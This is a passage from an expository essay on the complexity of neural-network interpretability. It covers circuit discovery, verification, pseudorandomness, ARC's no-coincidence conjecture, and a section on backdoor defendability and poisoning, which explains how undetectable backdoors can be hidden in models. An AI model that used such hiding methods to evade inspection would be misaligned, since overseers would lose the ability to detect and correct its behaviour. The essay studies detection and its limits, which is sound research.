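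They turn each question researchers ask about circuits into a problem with an exact input and output. To find a "sufficient circuit", for example, a program receives a network, an input vector x and a number u. It must return a set of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer on x when all other neurons are switched off, or report that there is none. The circuit may have to match the network only on given inputs (the local version) or on every possible input (the global version). Other versions require the smallest circuit, or one that contains no smaller sufficient circuit.

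The local problem is NP-complete. There are many candidate circuits, but checking one takes a single run. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because checking one candidate means showing that its output never differs from the network's, which is the "always zero" question again. A program can efficiently translate the local problem into a satisfiability problem and use solvers that engineers have spent decades improving, but under standard assumptions no efficient translation exists for the global problem.

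| Problem | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: find at most u neurons that transfer one input's output to other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: find at most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
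| Robustness: check that removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | efficient | open |
| "Gnostic" neurons: find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | efficient | open |

The first five problems in the table remain fixed-parameter intractable even if the network has few layers and few outputs and the requested set of neurons is small. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is hard even in networks with four layers and a single input neuron. Suppose an analyst wants a circuit of ten neurons in a network of 10,000. There are about 3 × 10³³ sets to try, and this kind of hardness means we shouldn't expect any method to avoid a running time in which the network's size is raised to a power that grows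 with the circuit's size. The search does become fixed-parameter tractable if the whole network has few neurons, as it must if it is both shallow and narrow. That isn't much help, because in such a network one could simply try every subset.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help in general either. For the first four problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit with at most 20 neurons more than the smallest one, or at most any other fixed number more. They also prove that none can get within whatever percentage of the optimum the user asks for. This second result alone doesn't exclude a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size. They also rule out efficient algorithms that make random choices and are right with high probability, algorithms that are always right and usually fast, and fast algorithms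 that are wrong in only a small number of cases.

The last of these doesn't cover typical networks, because "a small number" is very strict here. Theorems of this type usually rule out only algorithms whose number of errors grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, while the number of possible networks grows exponentially. An algorithm that failed on one network in a million would make far more errors than that, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

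The number of sufficient circuits in a network would indicate how likely a heuristic is to find one, but counting them is #P-complete on given inputs. #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula, and theorists generally believe it is harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

The tractable problems have simple algorithms. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a program can switch off neurons one after another until the output changes. The neurons still on just before the change form a sufficient circuit. The last neuron switched off is necessary to that circuit, but many of the others may be superfluous. To find gnostic neurons, a program runs both sets of examples and compares every activation with a threshold. This method is sound and complete, but only for a very limited test class. Checking robustness also becomes manageable if the set of neurons being tested is small.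 With 20 neurons and one input, about a million runs cover every combination.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why automated circuit discovery has had mixed success. Their example is Conmy and colleagues' 2023 algorithm, which tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its circuits can match the network on the test inputs and still contain superfluous parts or fail on other inputs. The explanation is plausible, though a poor heuristic could produce the same failures even if the problem were easy.

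### Explaining decisions by their inputs

Barceló and colleagues studied similar questions about a model's inputs to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. They compared ReLU networks with perceptrons, which have no hidden layers and compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and with binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. All the models took binary inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer.

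One question is whether flipping at most k inputs can change a given decision. This is easy to answer for a perceptron, because a program can rank the inputs by how far flipping each one would push the sum towards the threshold, then flip the top k. The problem is also in P for decision diagrams, but it is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The effect of flipping one input in a ReLU network can depend on all the others, so there may be no useful ranking.

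Another question is whether a decision has a sufficient reason of at most k input values, meaning a set of values that guarantees the decision whatever the remaining inputs are. This problem is in P for perceptrons and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks. It is also NP-complete for decision trees, although people often cite them as models that anyone can read. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

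However, the ranking of the models depends on the question. If some inputs are fixed, counting how many settings of the rest produce a "yes" is in P for decision diagrams but #P-complete for both perceptrons and ReLU networks. An efficient program can approximate the count as closely as desired for perceptrons, but under standard assumptions no efficient program can do so for ReLU networks.

Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the idea that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Using a finer analysis than ordinary complexity classes allow, they showed that the flipping problem is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, for networks whose weights have few digits and under a plausible assumption about fixed-parameter complexity. Ordinary complexity classes don't show this difference because the paper's hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers.

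Each of these questions is about a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare them with the corresponding questions about the whole model. They call a model more locally interpretable if the question about one decision is strictly easier, and more globally interpretable if the question about the whole model is strictly easier.

For sufficient reasons in ReLU networks, the global question is easier than the local one. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output in every case, like inputs 2, 5 and 9 in the parity network. The smallest such set is unique and consists of all the inputs that can change the output when flipped. To prove that it has more than k members, it is enough to name k + 1 inputs and, for each, show one case where flipping it changes the output. Deciding whether the set has at most k members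 is therefore in coNP, whereas the local question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

For perceptrons, by contrast, the local question is in P and the global one is harder. An input with a small weight makes a difference only if some combination of the other weights brings the sum close enough to the threshold. Finding such a combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

For circuits in ReLU networks, the global problem is harder than the local one, while for sufficient reasons the local problem is harder. This is because checking a circuit on one input takes one run, but checking a sufficient reason for even one decision means considering every setting of the remaining inputs.

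Researchers have since applied this kind of analysis to more types of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers models that combine several smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate functions of their inputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that process each input with a separate small network and add the results. Sufficient reasons are much easier to find in a network restricted this way, because the inputs don't interact. A program can work out how far each input could push the sum towards the other decision and fix the most influential first, much as with a perceptron. But a sum of functions of single inputs can't compute a parity of three inputs, so the restriction also removes some of the regularities that make general networks hard to analyse.

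### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems are about the hardest networks of each size. The proofs use networks designed to encode a formula or a graph, and gradient descent may never produce anything like them. If P ≠ NP, no procedure is both fast and exact on every network, but one can be exact on every network if it is sometimes slow. Whenever it finishes, its answer is proved for that network, even if nobody could have guaranteed beforehand that it would finish in time.

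Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues presented with their NP-completeness proof, is a procedure of this kind. If we fix whether each ReLU in a network is active or inactive, the verification problem becomes linear, and the standard simplex method can solve it. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of these states. Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property, repairs one inconsistent ReLU at a time, and splits the problem into active and inactive cases for a ReLU only when repeated repairs to it fail. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classifies Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem and discards the parts that can't contain a solution.

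Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when an intruder was distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, far fewer than the roughly 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations of 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest. Reluplex also found a mistake in one network, whose advice differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce.

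These results show that verification can be much easier in practice than in the worst case, but the networks were small and the properties mostly concerned limited regions of input space. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that small changes to an input never change the outputs much, anywhere in input space, but succeeded only on small networks. Such a proof requires a search over all inputs using two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

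Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and current ones can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, at least when the question is whether small changes to one image can affect the answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to certify that circuits in vision models stay close to the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. To reach this scale, verifiers often replace exact calculations with bounds on the output, and a verifier can't settle the question if its bounds are too loose. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, and most questions people have about them aren't limited to small changes around a single input.

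Adolfi and colleagues give several arguments for worst-case analysis. One is that so little is known about interpretability problems that it makes sense to ask first which ones are solvable without extra assumptions. This seems right as a starting point. They also suggest that worst-case results capture a lower bound on real-world difficulty, because circuit discovery methods often disagree and find unfaithful circuits. This argument is weaker. A theorem about the hardest networks gives no lower bound for the ones people train, and methods can disagree because they measure a component's importance differently.

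Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and call for research into which properties of a model determine how hard it is to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have internal structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against this, and point out that anyone who wants an algorithm with guarantees would have to identify the structure explicitly.

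Researchers who only want to find useful circuits need a method that works well on the networks they have. To guarantee that a fast detector will miss nothing, they also have to state a property that those networks share and prove that it makes the search easy. "Trained by gradient descent" is not yet such a property, because nobody has shown that it excludes the hard cases. NP-hardness doesn't show that training produces hard cases either, or that anyone could deliberately construct one and know that it was hard. Cryptographers, who need to construct hard cases, rely on stronger assumptions about average cases.

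## Can a regularity be invisible to every efficient method?

An encryption scheme is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to guess, so cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, and a program must be able to generate hard cases quickly. If such problems exist, a string can have a very short description that no efficient program can find, and a neural network can store that string.

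### One-way functions and pseudorandom bits

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient program can compute f(x) from x, but given f(x) for a random x, any efficient program has at most a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. "Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the input's length as the input gets longer. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer.

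Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse. Liu and Pass also note that one-way functions exist if and only if an efficient program can generate hard problems together with their solutions. A theorem showing that a problem is hard in the worst case doesn't provide such a program.

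A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. The generator only has to pass efficient tests, whereas Martin-Löf's combined test included every test a program can run, however long it takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, under which no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

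Passing a fixed set of tests is much easier than passing every efficient test. NumPy, a numerical library, uses a permuted congruential generator by default. Generators of this family can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, with an internal state of only 49 bits. Yet *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers learned to predict their output, even for parameters that were not in the training data. These generators are not pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense, and the trained transformer is an efficient test that distinguishes their output from random numbers.

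### A million memorised bits

Suppose a cryptographic generator turns a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, and someone trains a network until it correctly returns the bit at every position. In a programming language with the generator built in, a few hundred bits can describe the whole string by giving the seed and an instruction to run the generator. Fewer than 1 in 2^999,000 strings of this length have a description that short. If a regularity is anything that allows a shorter description, this string has an extremely strong one.

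Yet if the generator is secure, no efficient test will distinguish the table from coin tosses. Anyone who knows the seed can check the description in a fraction of a second, but finding the seed by brute force could take up to 3 × 10³⁸ guesses, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses per second. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Strictly speaking, the definitions concern seeds of growing length, since any search through 128-bit seeds takes a fixed amount of time.

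This table also has an efficient test, which is a program that already contains the seed. The regularity is invisible only in the sense that an efficient program written without knowledge of the random seed is unlikely to find it.

Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data. They look for the efficient probabilistic model that minimises the model's length plus the expected length of the data encoded with it. The model's length is the data's "epiplexity", or learnable structure, and the expected length of the encoded data is the part that looks random. For n bits from a generator, they prove that the random part is more than n − 2 − nε bits and the learnable structure is at most c + nε bits, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test has and c is a constant. Nearly all of the million bits therefore count as random, although only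 the 128 bits of the seed were chosen at random.

### Whether the network learned the generator

A network that memorised the table one entry at a time doesn't use the generator. Its training would have gone much the same way if the bits had come from coin tosses. The short description is true of the network's outputs, but the network hasn't learned it. A detector that returned a million separate entries would therefore have found everything the network had learned.

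Another network could give the same outputs by computing the generator from a seed stored in its weights. If training produced this mechanism, the network has learned the regularity, and a detector that returned a million entries would have missed the most important fact about the network, which is that it computes them from the seed. Black-box methods can't tell the two networks apart because their outputs are identical.

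With white-box access, counting the weights may be enough. Suppose the second network has 20,000 weights of 16 bits each, or 320,000 bits in total. The weights, plus a short program to run the network, then describe the million bits in about a third of their length, which proves that the table is not typical of coin tosses. If the network is laid out plainly, an analyst could also follow the generator's steps through the activations and perhaps read off the seed. The memorising network's size gives no such evidence, because a method that can store any million bits needs about a million bits of weights.

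Researchers have found networks of the second kind for weak generators. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the last, x, as the remainder when ax + c is divided by m. The transformers learned to predict sequences with values of a and c they had not seen, for m up to 2³². Tao and colleagues examined the embeddings and attention patterns and found that the models had learned to factorise m and work with the numbers digit by digit. Gradient descent can learn these generators because of the same weakness that makes them unsuitable for cryptography.

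### Liu and Pass's theorem

Time-limited Kolmogorov complexity is computable, unlike the ordinary version. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a fixed polynomial. Running every candidate program for t(n) steps is enough to compute Kᵗ(x), but this takes exponential time.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The equivalence holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε > 0 is any fixed constant.

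One direction of the proof shows how a detector would break cryptography. A random string almost certainly has no short description, while a generator's output always has one, made up of the seed and the generator's code. A program that computed Kᵗ correctly for every string could therefore tell the two apart. A program that is right only on most strings might fail on the generator's outputs, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed, so its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings.

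The other direction uses a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for t(n) steps, and returns the length and whatever the program printed. Reversing this function for a given length and string z means finding a program of that length that prints z. If no one-way functions existed, an efficient algorithm could do this for most random strings, at least at infinitely many string lengths. Trying program lengths in increasing order would then reveal both the shortest program and its length.

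Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help. If we guess that the shortest description of a 1,024-bit string is about 1,024 bits long, we will be within 20 bits of the correct length for all but roughly one string in a million, because so few strings are compressible. The exceptions include every string with substantial regularities. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than this kind of guess could be used to break one-way functions.

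So if one-way functions exist, no efficient detector can find the shortest fast description of every string, or even of all but a negligible share. But the theorem is about uniformly random strings, and trained networks are not uniformly random. Liu and Pass (2023), in *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that if a probabilistic version of Kᵗ is hard on average for strings from some source that an efficient program can sample, it is also hard on average for uniformly random strings. Both conditions are equivalent to the existence of one-way functions.

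Training from random starting weights is such a source. If finding short descriptions of trained networks were hard on average in this sense, one-way functions would exist. The converse doesn't follow, so cryptography could be secure even if short descriptions of trained networks are easy to find. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the 2020 theorem as a limit on what efficient procedures can recover "from the input alone". A developer usually has more information, including the training data and code.

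### When the weights don't help

Pseudorandomness is enough to defeat black-box tests, but a white-box detector can read the seed from the weights if they are laid out plainly. Ruling out white-box detectors requires a stronger assumption, usually that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a Boolean circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, no efficient program can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

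Suppose we write the memorising network and the generator network as Boolean circuits, pad them to the same size and obfuscate both. No efficient detector could then tell which circuit came from the generator network, and counting weights would no longer help. Obfuscation hides the original mechanism, but anyone can still run the circuits and observe their behaviour.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes earlier work showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, people can deliberately hide behaviours in a model so that no efficient inspection detects them.

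### Recognising one exceptional input

Christiano and colleagues study a much easier task than listing every regularity, which is to recognise whether a model is treating one given input as a rare exception. They define it as a game between an attacker and a defender, for a fixed class of functions that give yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
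2. The game draws an input x*, the trigger, at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which. The defender sees the function's full description.

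The class is "ε-defendable" with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ on a single input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

Whether a defender with unlimited time can win depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the 1,024 parities of ten bits (counting the empty one), it is 10. On the ten inputs that each have a single bit on, the parities produce all 2¹⁰ patterns, and a larger set would need more than 1,024 functions. ARC notes that for neural networks the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

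Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, or one half if that is higher. The defender can therefore win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To win, the defender learns a new function from random examples of the function it received and checks whether the two agree on the given input. It repeats this over many rounds and takes a majority vote. Each round uses few enough examples that they probably miss every input where f and f* differ. With a VC dimension of one million and an ε of one in ten billion, each round takes about two billion examples, and with enough rounds the defender loses at most about 0.15 per cent of games.

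In general, this strategy takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can run that algorithm in each round, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false if the class may include functions that take too long to compute, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that it is also false for efficiently computable functions.

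Decision trees show how white-box access can make defence faster than learning. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many tests an input goes through before it reaches a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more tests deep. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the trees would disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, which would be too many. The trigger must therefore reach a deep leaf in one of them, and that is probably the backdoored tree, because the attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random. This defence needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once.

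If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient strategy for the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits can win noticeably more than half the time, even when f and f* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would win easily, so the circuit's description contains all the information needed to spot the exception, but no efficient method can extract it. Since ReLU networks can imitate any Boolean circuit, under these assumptions no efficient white-box detector can list every such exception in every network.

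The theorem doesn't settle the question for more limited networks. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. These circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute without intermediate text, so a positive answer would also cover transformers used this way.

### What training from examples can hide

The attacker in this game can write down any function in the class, but ordinary training has to find one from data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this limits which rules a network can acquire through training. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs should get a special response, and the rule affects training only through the labels of randomly drawn examples. If an efficient training procedure produces a network that follows the rule on new inputs, then the procedure is an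 efficient learner for that rule, because anyone with as many labelled examples could run it and get such a network. A network therefore can't acquire a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

Kaneko also tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret constant, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 positive examples, the models followed the easy rule on new inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and separately trained models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. For the hard rule, both groups of models stayed within two percentage points of chance. The original models still reached 82 to 87 per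 cent on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the person trying to recover the rule has representative labelled examples, which may be hard to get if the special inputs are rare. It also concerns copying the rule rather than explaining it, and the copy is another neural network that may be just as hard to understand as the first.

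### Functions that gradient descent can't learn

The hard rule isn't long enough to be secure against every efficient method, so Kaneko attributes the failure to a limit of gradient-based learning that also affects parities. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities of 100 inputs, and no two are correlated. If the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, whatever the network computes. Its correlation with a randomly chosen parity is then typically 10⁻¹⁵ or less, and measuring it would take around 10³⁰ examples. The gradient consists of averages like these, so it is almost the same whichever parity is correct and barely helps training find the right one.

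But an efficient method can still learn parity. Each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns indicate which positions are relevant, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. This method fails if some labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe learning even sparse parities is computationally hard when there is a little noise in the labels.

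There is also no general theorem that gradient descent fails on parities. The standard lower bounds assume that the learner gets slightly inaccurate averages, with errors chosen by an adversary. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that ordinary gradient descent doesn't face such errors, so the bounds don't directly apply to it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a carefully designed starting network that doesn't depend on the parity to be learned. This is far from how people normally train networks, but a proof that training never produces a certain kind of structure would have to specify the architecture, the starting weights and the batch size.

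A network trained only on a million bits of a secure pseudorandom generator's output should memorise them as a lookup table, because a network that predicted new bits would break the generator. A network could learn the generator if its training data also included the seeds and intermediate steps, but then whoever prepared the data would already know the regularity.

It is less clear whether training can hide the mechanism behind a function that is easy to learn. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover this, since two networks can follow the same rule by different steps. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographically obfuscated circuit, but finds it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense. It points out that most of them remain largely opaque to researchers. This is weak evidence, because researchers may not have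 found the right methods yet.

ARC also notes that a developer can observe the whole training process, which may reveal regularities that are hidden in the final weights. In ARC's negative result for Boolean circuits, the defender would win easily if given the secret key that the attacker used. This is one reason to hope that explaining a network need not require more computation than training it.

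## Does every regularity have an explanation, and can a search find it?

ARC's research programme rests on this hope. ARC wants explanations in a formal language that a program can use to predict what a network does, even if they are as long as the network and no person could read them. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the programme as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable. Both bets would have to be right for a detector to miss nothing.

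### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians trust some unproved statements, such as that the digits of pi appear equally often. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from his answer, which is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of pi's digits were 3s, somebody should be able to explain why, with or without a proof. Nobody has seen any sign of such a reason, so the digits probably do appear equally often.

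Chebyshev's bias is a real pattern that looks like a coincidence. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. So an explanation in Gowers's sense doesn't have to be a proof.

The presumption of independence gives a naive estimate, so we can define a coincidence more clearly as a difference between that estimate and the truth that is too large to be luck. Gowers's principle then implies that some argument explains the difference.

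The Hadamard conjecture is one difficult case for the view that every regularity has an explanation. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports that ARC looked for a simple argument for it and found none. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or that everyone has overlooked a simple explanation.

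### A conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC proposed a precise version for Boolean circuits. A gate is reversible if its output determines its input. A Boolean circuit C made of such gates, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out, only rearranges the 2³ⁿ possible strings. Call C "zero-avoiding" if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives C and an explanation string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

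- for every zero-avoiding C, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible Boolean circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The outrageous coincidence is that C is zero-avoiding. For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If C rearranged the set of all strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

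Yet some circuits are zero-avoiding for an obvious reason. For example, if C flips every bit, it turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones. The conjecture implies that every zero-avoiding circuit has some feature that a fairly short π can convey to V, and that most random circuits lack such a feature.

V doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose C leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of causing a failure, so C is zero-avoiding with a probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent. When C is zero-avoiding, the only explanation π can contain is that C leaves the first n bits unchanged, and V has to accept it. V will then also accept circuits with the same layout that aren't zero-avoiding, because this kind of explanation makes a property unsurprising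 without proving that it holds.

ARC chose reversible circuits after two simpler attempts failed. The first used ordinary Boolean circuits and the property "always outputs 1". Some natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute a constant, so this property is often unsurprising. A verifier could also do well without any π by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling could easily miss a rare all-zero output, so it was no longer enough, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Deep enough random reversible circuits should behave like random rearrangements, because researchers conjecture that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

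### A weaker form of NP = coNP

Checking whether a reversible Boolean circuit is zero-avoiding is coNP-hard. To see why, take any Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit that receives three n-bit strings x, y and z and returns them unchanged if D(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit is therefore zero-avoiding if and only if D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" where this construction gives "unsatisfiable".)

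If V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. ARC weakens the requirement by letting V make mistakes on a small share of random circuits.

The 99 per cent figure is not essential, at least under one extra assumption. Suppose V wrongly accepts some circuits. Each mistake has short evidence, consisting of the π that V accepted and an input that breaks the property. Checking whether V wrongly accepts C is therefore an NP question, and an efficient program can translate it into a second circuit C′ that is zero-avoiding exactly when V does not wrongly accept C. A stricter verifier can require a π that V accepts for each circuit. If C is zero-avoiding, so is C′, and both explanations exist. If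 V wrongly accepts C, then C′ is not zero-avoiding, and the stricter verifier still rejects C if V rejects C′.

The extra assumption is that, with suitable translations, each round catches at least a fixed share δ of the remaining mistakes. After m rounds, V would then accept at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ of the circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. The running time and the length of π may grow exponentially in 1 divided by the allowed share of mistakes, so this falls short of proving NP = coNP. It does show that the conjecture is stronger than it looks, and the proof's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

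Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Refuting it would imply that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC believes the conjecture but suspects that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, because no proof could rule out a circuit that is zero-avoiding by chance. ARC thinks someone could still find a specific verifier that probably works.

Proving the conjecture would still leave major problems unsolved. The conjecture allows π to be polynomially longer than the circuit, although ARC thinks π could be nearly as short as the circuit. The strings that V accepts might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture also concerns only whether π exists, but a detector has to find it.

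### The matching sampling principle

ARC's more recent work concerns a network's average output, which we can estimate by sampling. If we run the network on N random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the belief that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. It splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, both random strings of bits, and asks for the average output over x in a given context. The matching sampling principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is a π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

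- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]];
- G is mechanistic.

Taking 1/ε² random samples achieves exactly these two bounds, so only the third condition rules out sampling. ARC has no formal definition of that condition. Roughly, G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, and ARC's rule of thumb is that G shouldn't use random or pseudorandom sampling. Suppose π suggests an average of 0, and G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because it has no information about the network's structure that connects those inputs to the others.

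Such a cautious estimator could match sampling only if π described all the relevant structure. ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs whose average output is 0.49, although a naive estimate gives 0.5. Ten thousand samples are enough to notice the gap. One possible cause is that several gates share the same inputs. For instance, treating the two halves of "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the correct value is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. If π includes the shared input, G can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

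Another possibility is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. There is nothing more to explain about the 49 per cent. π only needs to identify the inputs that matter, and G can then run all 1,024 cases. The same method works for the parity network. Once π identifies inputs 2, 5 and 9, G can compute the average exactly from eight runs, even if the network has a thousand inputs.

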